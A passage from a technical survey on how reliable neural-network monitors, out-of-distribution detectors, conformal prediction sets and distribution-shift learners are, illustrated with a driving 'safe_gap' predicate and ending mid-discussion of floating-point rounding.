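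In tests with four image datasets and three types of network, SelfChecker raised an alarm for 60.56% of wrong answers and 2.04% of right ones. Xiao and colleagues assume that inputs in operation resemble the training data. SelfChecker therefore predicts errors on familiar inputs, and these results are little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

The comparison used 29 small networks that make yes-or-no predictions from tables of data about diabetes patients, house prices, bank customers and credit applicants. For the more accurate networks, DeepInfer had an average recall of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.84, compared with 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. Recall is the share of positive cases that a tool identifies, precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

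These figures look excellent until one checks what "positive" means. In the table behind them, a positive case is a *right* answer from the network, so a recall of 0.98 means that DeepInfer accepted 98% of the right answers. It doesn't show how many wrong ones it caught. One of the diabetes networks gave 119 right answers and 34 wrong ones. DeepInfer accepted 118 of the right answers and 33 of the wrong ones, which gives a recall of 0.99 and an F1 score of 0.87. A monitor that accepts everything would have a recall of 1 and practically the same F1 score. (Another table in the paper has DeepInfer rejecting 43 of this network's answers, so the two tables can't describe the same run.)

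SelfChecker was also at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues had designed it for image classifiers, and Ahmed and colleagues found that it can't handle the single-output networks common in this test. It crashed on five of the bank networks and gave the same verdict for every input on 15 others.

Ahmed and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong answers. They seem to have calculated it from the totals for each of the 29 networks. The bank data have 2,116 test rows and 28 features, while the diabetes data have 153 rows and 8 features, so the bank networks would have more violations and more wrong answers even if the two were unrelated.

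### What followed DeepInfer

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tried to reproduce both tools' results. For DeepInfer, they obtained the published numbers on the diabetes and house-price networks but not on the others. They could not reproduce the table comparing DeepInfer with SelfChecker, partly because the counts of right and wrong answers seemed to be swapped. SelfChecker's published results were more reproducible. On its original image classifier, SelfChecker caught 64% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 3% of right ones.

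The team then rewrote parts of both tools and compared them using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. On the networks for tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41 and SelfChecker 0.33. But the counts printed for DeepInfer are inconsistent. One bank network made 202 mistakes, yet the printed figures for mistakes caught and missed total 648. The printed counts also make DeepInfer's accuracy exactly equal to the accuracy of the network it monitors in all 30 cases. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 0.41 probably measures something other than how well DeepInfer detects mistakes.

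DeepInfer accepted every answer from three of the networks, one of which was wrong about half the time. This finding doesn't depend on the counts above.

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that looks for conditions on the neurons of an inner layer rather than on the raw inputs. The tool runs the network on many examples and records the neurons' values. It then trains a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no tests, to predict the network's behaviour from those values. Each path through the tree that leads to only one outcome becomes a rule, such as "if these ten neurons lie within these limits, the network correctly answers 5". That rule covered 4,332 training images of handwritten digits. On test images, it was right every time it applied, and it applied to 78% of the relevant ones.

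Unlike DeepInfer, Prophecy can pass a rule to a verifier. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy shrinks the region the rule covers and tries again, until only a single known example is left. A completed proof is sound, though it may cover only a small region. It proves that the network will answer "5", but not that the image shows a 5. A proved rule used as a runtime monitor therefore gives only statistical evidence about whether the network's answer is right.

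### Two families of out-of-distribution detectors

DeepInfer and SelfChecker are designed to predict errors. Much more research has been done on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different population than the training data. A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score falls below a threshold. Most detectors calculate the score from a classifier already trained for another task, in one of two ways.

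One family uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier computes a raw score fₖ(x) for each class k and converts these scores into probabilities:

pₖ(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The best-known detector takes the largest of them, the maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = maxₖ pₖ(x).

The detector relies on the network giving less decisive probabilities for inputs unlike its training data, but this can fail, as it does in safe_gap. With only two answers, the probability of "true" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). For a gap of 50 m at 20 m/s, the score is 0.125 and the probability is only 53%. If a faulty sensor reports 2,000 m, the score is 24.5 and the probability is practically 100%. The detector would therefore flag the ordinary call much more readily than the faulty reading.

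The other family measures distance from the training data. It uses the network's features e(x), which are the values in the layer just before the class scores. The developer calculates the mean μ꜀ of the features for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis score is

s(x) = −min꜀ (e(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ꜀).

With a single feature and a single class, this is minus the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. With several features, it also depends on their covariance. Suppose the features are speed and gap, with a correlation of 0.8 in the training data because fast drivers keep longer gaps. If both are two standard deviations above average, the squared distance is only 4.4. If the speed is two above and the gap two below, it is 40, and an alarm is useful because the car is fast and close. But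 a slow car with a long gap also gets 40, although safe_gap handles it correctly.

Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random foreign input a lower score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. They also report how many foreign inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

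### The wrong question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure what the user wants to know, which is whether an input comes from a different population. The confidence score shows whether the network is unsure which of its known labels to choose, and the distance score shows whether the input has unusual features. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes, so it need not learn what separates those classes from everything else.

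Their clearest example is a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it does with 95% accuracy. When the team showed it dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because the features that separate a cat from an aeroplane or a truck also fit a dog. The Mahalanobis detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features themselves by building an oracle, a simple linear classifier trained to tell familiar images from foreign ones. It used features extracted by four image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The oracle had a large advantage, because a real detector never sees the foreign images in advance, but it still could not clearly separate the harder sets.

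The oracle can draw only a flat boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might separate them better, so Li and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that no method based on the same features could avoid the oracle's remaining error. Their result is still informative, because the usual detectors did worse than the oracle even though a Mahalanobis detector can draw curved boundaries.

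A second experiment shows why they did worse. Using the foreign images to select the most useful directions in the feature space raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one set of foreign images made detection worse on others. A developer who doesn't know what foreign inputs will look like can't make this selection.

Confidence scores are unreliable for detecting foreign inputs because they can be low on familiar inputs and high on foreign ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Detectors that rely on confidence could hardly distinguish these familiar photographs from foreign ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Foreign images of striped textures produced confidence as high as familiar photographs did, and detection was close to chance.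 Across 14 networks, detectors missed more than 60% of foreign images on average at the 95% threshold. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they missed more than nine in ten examples from two other datasets.

Li and colleagues also tested the usual remedies:

- Adding an "anything else" class works only for foreign inputs that resemble the examples in it. A network that learned keyboards and porcupines as its classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but not hamsters and mice.
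- Training the network to be unsure about a set of foreign images improved detection on most tests with new classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the network should have been able to handle.
- Several methods measure how uncertain the training data leave the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, so detection got worse with more data.
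- A generative model estimates how probable an input x is under the training distribution, written p(x). Whether x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign)/p(x), which also requires knowing how probable x is among foreign inputs. In the experiments, better models of the training data often made worse detectors.

Results improved slowly with larger networks and more varied training data. Even with the largest network tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's error on the hardest set was more than 5%.

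### What recent benchmarks add

The dog example depends on a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Developers now often start from a large pretrained network whose features describe far more than the task requires. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) test such networks in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They leave the pretrained network unchanged and fit two detectors to its features for unlabelled examples of familiar inputs. One is a Mahalanobis score with a single mean for all the data. The other is a small extra network trained to estimate whether an input's features are typical of their neighbourhood in the feature space.

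With a strong pretrained image network, the second detector reached an AUROC of 94.3% on a test that researchers had considered hard. The test was to tell apart two collections of small photographs that look alike but share no classes. Earlier methods had needed labels and further training to reach that score. Across 59 combinations of network and task, both detectors improved as the networks did, and they performed almost equally well with the strongest networks. For a language model with 4 billion parameters, the check takes only 5.4 milliseconds, so a program could run it before the model starts to answer.

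This weakens the claim that detection from features is hopeless, but it doesn't refute the main argument. Li and colleagues agree that broad pretraining helps. An AUROC of 94.3% also means that in about 6% of random pairs of one foreign and one familiar input, the detector scores the foreign input as more familiar. That figure applies to the foreign inputs in that test.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 82% for maximum softmax probability on ImageNet, but about 60% of the foreign images were still accepted at the 95% threshold. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that performance depends on what the foreign element looks like. When ink marks on an image resembled the region that the classifier relies on, a detector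 that measures the distance to the nearest training examples had an AUROC of 84%. When the marks looked different from that region, the AUROC fell to 62%. A person would probably expect the marks that stand out to be easier to detect.

Using a bigger model doesn't remove the need to detect inputs it can't handle. In *OODBench* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, all models did significantly worse on the harder unfamiliar examples than on familiar ones, and several scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

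### Detectors for known kinds of shift

A developer who knows what is likely to go wrong can avoid much of this difficulty. Guérin and colleagues cite one detector that separates sunny road images from rainy and snowy ones, and another that looks for abnormal rain in a driving simulator. For the camera version of safe_gap, a developer could collect pictures of icy roads and train a separate classifier to recognise ice. Ice is then a narrowly defined "anything else" class, which works because, as Li and colleagues explain, the training examples resemble the ones in operation.

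Such a detector covers only the shift that the developer thought of. An ice detector is no use for detecting a flooded road or a dirty lens, and Li and colleagues point out that self-driving cars keep encountering new situations. But its result is much easier to use in a contract, because callers can understand the precondition "the road is not icy" and developers can measure how often the detector is wrong.

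### Predicting errors instead of novelty

Guérin and colleagues question whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is the right goal. A program needs to reject wrong answers, and an unfamiliar input matters only if it leads to one. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject right answers to unfamiliar inputs, such as "false" for a 30 m gap on ice, and accept wrong answers to familiar ones, such as "true" for a 39 m gap on a dry road.

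Suppose half the inputs are their original photographs, which the classifier gets right 93.7% of the time, and half are slightly brightened ones, which it gets right 80.4% of the time. A detector that perfectly identifies brightened photographs rejects all of them and accepts all the originals. It discards about four right answers for every wrong one and still misses about a quarter of the errors. If the photographs are brightened to the next level, where accuracy is 55.2%, the detector catches 88% of the errors, but more than half of the answers it rejects are right.

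Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend rating monitors by the network errors they catch, which is easy to do when the test data have labels. They compared six monitors in 54 scenarios covering new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks, and concluded that the best detector of novelty is not necessarily the best detector of errors. They also found that a monitor works better if the developer removes the training examples that the network gets wrong before fitting the monitor, because it otherwise learns to treat those examples as safe.

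Predicting errors is more useful to a caller than detecting unfamiliar inputs. Confidence scores also suit this goal better, because doubt about the label at least concerns the answer, but they are still far from reliable. Xiao and colleagues found that 75% of one image classifier's wrong answers had a maximum softmax probability above 70%. That figure would be more informative alongside the same share for right answers, which is probably higher. Predicting errors doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar inputs. A developer needs labelled data to measure how many errors a monitor catches, and may have none from the situations that matter most. A network that has never learned the class "dog" gets every dog wrong, so when inputs come from new classes, detecting novelty is the same task as detecting errors, except for the errors the network makes on familiar classes.

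### What a caller may conclude when there is no alarm

If a monitor raises no alarm, the answer is more likely to be right, and the size of the improvement depends on three rates. Let e be the share of the network's answers that are wrong, t the share of wrong answers that trigger an alarm, and a the share of right answers that do. The probability that an answer is wrong although there was no alarm is

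e(1 − t) / (e(1 − t) + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

When Pinconschi and colleagues repeated SelfChecker's image test, the network was wrong 19.6% of the time. Rejecting the answers the monitor flagged usefully cut the error rate by more than half, but 704 of the 8,510 remaining answers (8.3%) were still wrong.

The 8.3% also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If the inputs change and the network is wrong 60% of the time, the formula gives 36%, even if SelfChecker still catches the same share of errors. It may well catch a smaller share, because it learned what is normal from the old data.

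The same reasoning applies to detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and 60% of those get past the detector, while 95% of familiar inputs pass, then 6.6% of the accepted inputs are unfamiliar. A caller can rely on that figure only if the unfamiliar inputs resemble those in the benchmark, and usually nobody knows whether they do.

A range check supports a firmer conclusion when it comes with a proof. If a verifier has shown that "true" implies d ≥ 2v for all permitted values, and the check confirms that d and v are permitted, then a gap for which safe_gap returns true is at least two seconds long, whether the road is icy or dry. The proof doesn't show that two seconds is enough. For a given distance and speed, a monitor that reads only d and v provides no further information about whether there is ice. The contract therefore has to list a dry road as a precondition,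 and the caller has to establish it from information that safe_gap doesn't receive.

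## What does a statistical guarantee promise, and when does it lapse?

Monitors such as SelfChecker come with error rates measured on one test set. Conformal prediction uses calibration data, which, like a test set, are labelled examples held back from training, to produce a guarantee with a stated precondition. It replaces the network's single answer with a prediction set, which contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 95%.

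### From scores to sets

Suppose a camera version of safe_gap gives a probability for "true" and another for "false". The developer chooses α, the share of calls on which the set may miss the right answer, here 0.05. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Give each of the n calibration examples a score that is high when the network does badly. A typical score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer.
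2. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 99 examples this is the 95th smallest.
3. For a new image, return every answer whose score is at most the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3:

| Probability of "true" | Probability of "false" | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
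| 0.9 | 0.1 | {true} |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | {true, false} |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | {false} |

If the network is accurate, the threshold may be as low as 0.2, and then neither answer in the middle row qualifies, so the set is empty. The program can treat an empty set as {true, false}, because adding answers to a set never removes the right one.

The prediction set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with probability at least 1 − α if the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 calibration examples, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable, but the condition fails for consecutive frames from one drive, or when the calibration data was collected in summer and the new example comes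 from a winter road.

This argument holds regardless of the network's quality. A poor network produces high scores and therefore a high threshold, so the predicate mostly returns {true, false}, which always contains the correct answer but gives the caller no information. The predicate also returns {true, false} when there are fewer than 19 calibration examples at α = 0.05, because the formula then requires a rank higher than the number of scores.

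### An average over calls

The 95% is an average over all inputs, so it is a poor guide to any one of them. Suppose 5% of the images show wet roads, and the prediction set contains the right answer for 97% of dry roads but only 57% of wet ones. The average is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 57% = 95%, so the guarantee holds even though the set misses the right answer on 43% of wet roads. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration examples, the true coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

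A caller usually acts on a set with one answer, and those sets can be wrong more often than α. Suppose the car accelerates only when the set is {true}. Accelerating is unsafe if the right answer is "false", and the set misses the right answer on at most 5% of all calls. But if the set is {true} on only 20% of calls, all the misses could fall among them, making a quarter of the accelerations unsafe.

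A developer mainly concerned about unsafe gaps can calibrate on examples of them alone. The set then contains "false" for at least 95% of unsafe gaps, so the car accelerates on at most 5% of them. This is a statistical version of the one-sided guarantee that "true" implies d ≥ 2v. It doesn't weaken if unsafe gaps become more common, as long as they remain the same kind. The guarantee requires enough labelled examples of unsafe gaps, and it doesn't limit how often the car brakes needlessly.

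### When the set contains both answers

An ordinary "if" needs one answer. Ramalingam, Park and Bastani (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction*, solve this by running the program on sets, much as a program analyser does. When the condition is {true, false}, the program runs both branches and combines the results:

```
if safe_gap(image, v):
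    speed_limit = 30
else:
    speed_limit = 20
# safe_gap gives {true, false}, so speed_limit is {20, 30}
```

If every prediction set contains its right answer, the final set contains the output the program would give with a perfect network. A set of outputs works for calculations, but a program controlling a car has to choose one when it acts, because the car can't accelerate and brake at once.

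*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a program reads four handwritten digits from a ledger and counts the amounts above 5. The network returns a set of possible values for each digit: {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The uncertainty about the third digit doesn't affect the count, because 6 and 9 are both above 5. Only the second digit leaves the count uncertain, since it could be 0 or 8, so the result is {2, 3}.

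The work of trying every combination grows quickly. Five digits with four possible values each have 4⁵ = 1024 combinations. Programs can save work by replacing a set with a simpler one that contains it, such as the range from 0 to 8 for {0, 8}. The extra values can make the result less precise, as in neuro-aware analysis. When the whole program is known in advance, Ramalingam and colleagues reduce this loss of precision by applying conformal prediction again at intermediate points.

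### Ten calls and one guarantee

Suppose a program calls ten predicates, each with α = 0.05. By the union bound, the probability that at least one set misses its right answer is at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the guarantee for the final result is only 50%. If the misses were independent, the guarantee would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, but they may not be, because the calls may all read the same blurred image.

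Guaranteeing 95% for the whole program this way requires α = 0.005 for each call. That takes at least 199 calibration examples per predicate and produces larger sets. In a loop, the developer may not know how many calls there will be.

Alternatively, the developer can calibrate the whole program. They run it on complete tasks with known final answers and widen all the prediction sets together until enough of the final sets contain the right answer. A missed digit that doesn't change the count no longer matters. Because the calibration data are whole tasks, the guarantee applies to new tasks from the same population and covers only the final result.

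*QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds this into a programming language for code that language models write. One example program checks whether an image contains an alcoholic drink. It finds all the drinks with an object detector, uses another model to check whether each one has alcohol, and returns true if any result is "yes". An ordinary detector finds two objects and misses two. The conformal detector returns two definite objects and two possible ones, so there are four possible lists of drinks. The alcohol check also returns a set for each drink, either {yes}, {no} or {yes, no}. The program's final set is {yes}, because the uncertain objects don't affect the answer.

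Quasar first sets a threshold for each model and then scales all the thresholds with a single number, chosen on held-out tasks. The team tested it on 1,000 questions about everyday images and on AgentDojo, a set of 93 tasks for an AI assistant, and divided each set at random 100 times. The target was that at most 10% of the final sets should miss the right answer:

| | Image questions | AgentDojo |
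|---|---|---|
| Final sets that missed the right answer | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| Tasks without a single definite answer | 58.2% | 84.1% |

Both averages meet the target, but on AgentDojo the program gave one definite answer on only about 16% of tasks. If all the misses fell among those answers, they would make up 54% of them (8.6/15.9). Mell and colleagues don't report how many did. The share of misses on AgentDojo also varied between random divisions, with a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points, so some divisions were far above 10%.

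The team excluded a third benchmark from this test. In that benchmark, a model answers questions from about 100 documents. The intermediate results are free text, so it's hard to define a set of possible values for them.

### Making the sets smaller

Asking the user questions can shrink a set. The tool in Barnaby and colleagues looks for a program that fits a user's examples, and asks the questions that rule out as many candidate programs as possible. If the user says that the second digit in the ledger is 0, the possible counts shrink from {2, 3} to {2}. The tool also works backwards from known results. If a program counts the digits below 4 and should return 2, the second digit must be 0, because the third and fourth are certainly too large. On 112 tasks, the tool found the intended program in 98% of cases after an average of 4.9 questions. Earlier methods, which relied on the network's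 single answers, found it in at most 65%.

Bortolotti and colleagues use the program's rules instead. Their models first recognise parts of an input, such as two digits, and then derive a result, such as the sum. They calibrate one set of candidates for the parts and another for the result, then remove any candidate that the rules can't match to one in the other set, which never takes more than one pass. Suppose the possible pairs are (3, 6) and (5, 6), and the possible sums are 9 and 10. The pair (5, 6) adds up to 11, which isn't in the second set, and no pair adds up to 10, so only (3, 6) and 9 remain. Earlier methods did less. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, calibrated only the final result, according to Bortolotti and colleagues. Ramalingam and colleagues corrected the final results but left impossible combinations among the parts.

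The smaller sets have a weaker guarantee. The right answer remains only if both original sets contained the truth, so combining two 90% guarantees gives an 80% guarantee. On chest X-rays, the average number of possible combinations of symptoms fell from 5.3 to 2.9, and coverage fell from 91% to 83%. The guarantee also depends on the rule being right. In one dataset, dogs and horses share the same listed attributes, as do cars and trucks, so the attributes identify only 80% of cases correctly. This lowers the guaranteed coverage of the final result to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%, although measured coverage was 89%.

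A doctor may prefer to fix the size of the set and learn its coverage. A variant of the method guaranteed average coverage of 82% with a limit of two final results and 77% with a limit of five combinations for the X-rays. The measured coverage was 91% and 89%, respectively.

### Database filters answered by a language model

Some databases now accept predicates in plain language, such as "this summary is accurate". *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced one such system, LOTUS. Asking a large language model about every row is slow and expensive, so LOTUS has a cheaper model score every row and applies two thresholds to the scores, like the two-threshold version of safe_gap. Rows above the upper threshold count as true, rows below the lower one count as false, and the large model decides the rest.

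LOTUS chooses the thresholds from a sample of rows labelled by the large model. The user sets targets for precision and recall, counting matching rows as positives, and the maximum probability δ that the filter fails to meet those targets. In a fact-checking test with targets of 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the filter made the program 1.7 times faster and kept 99.8% of its accuracy.

The guarantee covers agreement with the large model, which can itself be wrong. *Semantic Operators* defines correct behaviour as the output of a "gold algorithm", which for a filter means asking the large model about every row. Suppose the large model accepts 100 rows, 30 of them wrongly. A filter that returns exactly those rows has a precision of 100% under the guarantee but 70% in reality. A guarantee of accuracy against the true answers would require people to label the sample and count the large model's mistakes too.

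Even the weaker guarantee often fails. In *ACTIS*, Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026) ran such filters repeatedly on 42 benchmarks with a target of 95% and δ = 0.05. LOTUS missed the target in significantly more than 5% of runs on 90.5% of the benchmarks, and ScaleDoc, a similar system, did so on 64.3%. In the worst case, LOTUS fell more than 76 percentage points short.

These failures come from the statistics rather than from unusual data, since the sample is drawn from the same table that the filter then processes. Trying many thresholds and keeping one that passes a test gives bad thresholds many chances to pass by luck. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. LOTUS also uses normal-approximation bounds, as *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (2026) describes, and these are unreliable when few rows match.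 If a sample contains only two matching rows and the filter finds both, the estimated recall is 100% with no apparent uncertainty.

Marchant and colleagues' own system labels rows in batches and stops when it has enough evidence. Checking an ordinary test after every batch would eventually produce a false pass, so they use tests that remain valid at any stopping time. One works like a bet against the claim that the filter misses its target. The tester starts with 1 unit of capital, gains a little with each success and loses a lot with each failure. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. With a target of 95% and a fixed bet that multiplies the capital by 1.05 after each success, reaching 20 units takes at least 62 successes.

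For efficiency, the system can also use an approximate test, which is strictly valid only for large samples, with extra safeguards for small ones. None of the 42 benchmarks showed a violation of the guarantee. On 39 of them, the system needed no more calls to the large model than the only other sound method, and up to 5.1 times fewer. A filter with two models doesn't always save money, though. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) points out that the cheaper model must still read every row, so the total cost can exceed that of using the large model alone.

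### When the inputs change

Unlike a database, which can sample the rows it is about to process, a car can't sample next month's roads. In the example with 97% coverage on dry roads and 57% on wet ones, a month in which half the roads are wet lowers average coverage to 77%. The program still returns sets of the usual form, and nothing in them reveals the loss. Similarly, a learned Bloom filter gives no sign that changed queries have raised its false-positive rate. Deliberate changes can do more damage. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* notes that adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to mislead the network, often cause a significant loss of coverage.

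If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting can restore the average guarantee. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were before. Wet roads rose from 5% to 50% of inputs, so each wet example gets a weight of 10, and each dry one gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The threshold is the score below which 95% of the total weight lies, with a small correction for the weight of the new example.

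Weighting the calibration examples makes the result depend heavily on a few of them. If 1,000 calibration examples include 50 wet ones, the usual formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives 190. This makes the threshold much less precise, and the prediction sets usually grow because the hard cases count for more. In practice the developer must also estimate the weights, and any error in them weakens the guarantee.

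Reweighting cannot help with a kind of input that is missing from the calibration data, such as an icy road. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. For the version of safe_gap that reads only d and v, ice changes the right answer for the same two numbers, so reweighting doesn't help even if the developer knows about the ice.

### A learner that may refuse

Reweighting requires some knowledge of how the population has changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, assume nothing about the new inputs. Their learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples of the new inputs. It then either refuses or accepts and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

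- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the new population.
- Completeness: if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

A useful learner needs both soundness and completeness, because it could satisfy soundness alone by always refusing and completeness alone by always accepting. It makes one decision about the whole population, unlike a detector for single inputs.

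These conditions assume that one rule from a known class labels both populations correctly. If no rule does, the error bound grows with λ, the smallest total error that any single rule in the class makes on the two populations. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid this. For example, if drivers keep the same speeds and gaps on icy roads as on dry ones, completeness requires the learner to accept. But no rule based on d and v is right on both dry and icy roads, so λ is large, and nobody can calculate it without labels from icy roads.

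The obvious test would be to check whether the two distributions are equal, but even in simple cases this takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Klivans and colleagues compare only moments, which are averages of products of the inputs. Suppose speed and gap are standardised and have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. If fast drivers start to follow closely and the correlation becomes −0.8, both means and both standard deviations may stay the same, but the average of speed × gap changes from 0.8 to −0.8. The algorithm works as follows:

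1. Estimate the moments of the new inputs up to some degree k, and refuse if any of them differs too much from the training distribution's.
2. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree k to the training data and use its sign as the answer.

Comparing moments is sound for rules bounded below and above by two polynomials whose average squared difference is small on the training distribution. That squared difference is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on the distribution's moments. If the moments of the new inputs match, the average is also small on those inputs, and the rule is close to both polynomials there on average.

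The method covers decision trees, shallow logical formulas, halfspaces (rules with one flat boundary) and combinations of several halfspaces. The training inputs must follow a simple distribution, such as a bell curve in every direction or independent fair coin flips. For a decision tree with s nodes and d inputs, the running time is about d to the power log(s/ε).

The predicate safe_gap is a halfspace, and halfspaces allow a more direct test. Suppose training has narrowed the constant 2.5 to between 2.4 and 2.6. The answer is then in doubt only for gaps between about 1.92v and 2.08v. If distances and speeds are spread evenly over their ranges, 1.6% of inputs lie in that strip. The learner counts how many new inputs fall in it, which requires no labels, and refuses if there are too many. This check works on its own for boundaries through the origin, like this one, but in general it has to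 be combined with moment matching.

Klivans and colleagues prove that, for some classes, any learner meeting their two conditions needs time exponential in d, the number of inputs. These classes include monotone functions of yes/no inputs, where changing an input from "no" to "yes" never changes the answer from true to false, and convex sets, which are regions without dents or holes. Ordinary learners for both take time of roughly 2 to the power √d. With 100 inputs and ignoring constants, an ordinary learner would need about a thousand steps, while one meeting the two conditions would need about 10³⁰.

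### What later work added

Halfspaces become difficult too if nearly all the training examples have the same answer. *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) gives faster algorithms for combinations of halfspaces. It also proves that no efficient algorithm of a very common type can handle even one general halfspace unless each answer makes up at least a fraction ε of the training examples. A developer who trains safe_gap almost entirely on safe gaps can't expect such a guarantee.

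Assumptions about the training distribution are also hard to avoid. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that without such assumptions, refusing a whole population is computationally as hard as refusing single inputs with a comparable guarantee. Learning halfspaces this way is then at least as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory. The difficulty disappears if the learner can request correct answers for inputs it chooses during training. Providing those answers is easy for safe_gap, but a developer can't easily obtain a labelled photograph of an arbitrary road.

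Sometimes the obstacle is the number of samples rather than computing time. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart*, describe a set of n possible inputs in which all but √n have the same answer. With a million inputs, only 1,000 are exceptions. If all inputs are equally common, a learner that sees one labelled example and always repeats its answer has an expected error of around 0.2%. But the error could be large if the exceptions were common. Ruling this out takes on the order of 1,000 unlabelled examples, and with fewer, nobody can certify the classifier even if it is excellent.

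Completeness applies only when the training and test distributions are identical, so a learner may refuse because of a tiny, harmless change. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) studies learners that must tolerate a small shift θ. In three of its results, the error bound contains the term 4√θ. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore adds 0.4 to the error bound, which is too much for most predicates.

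*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to neural networks, giving the first efficient algorithms for networks that predict a number, such as a distance. If the learner accepts, its error on the new population exceeds the best network's training error by at most λ + ε, where λ is again the best combined error on both populations. For networks with one hidden layer of smooth neurons and a well-behaved, bounded training distribution, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs and 1/ε.

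In theory, the algorithm can handle deeper networks. For a broad class of networks with t layers and k neurons in the first hidden layer, its running time contains 2 to a power of about k√k · 2ᵗ⁻¹/ε. With ten layers and 100 neurons, that exponent is more than 500,000 before dividing by ε. The algorithm also trains its own predictor, a polynomial fitted by kernel regression, and compares its error with that of the best network in the class, so it can't certify a camera network that a developer has already trained.

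## Does a proof about the network hold for the code that runs?

The algebraic proof that safe_gap is correct treats the score as an exact real number. A processor keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every step, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function from the ideal network defined by the mathematical formula. Most verifiers, including Marabou and α,β-CROWN, check the ideal network.

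### Precision and order

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, like scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 significant bits, or about seven decimal digits, and double precision keeps 53, or about sixteen. Above 2²⁴ (16,777,216), single precision can't represent every whole number, so 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

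Double precision reaches the same limit at 2⁵³. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this to show that the order of operations also affects the result. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

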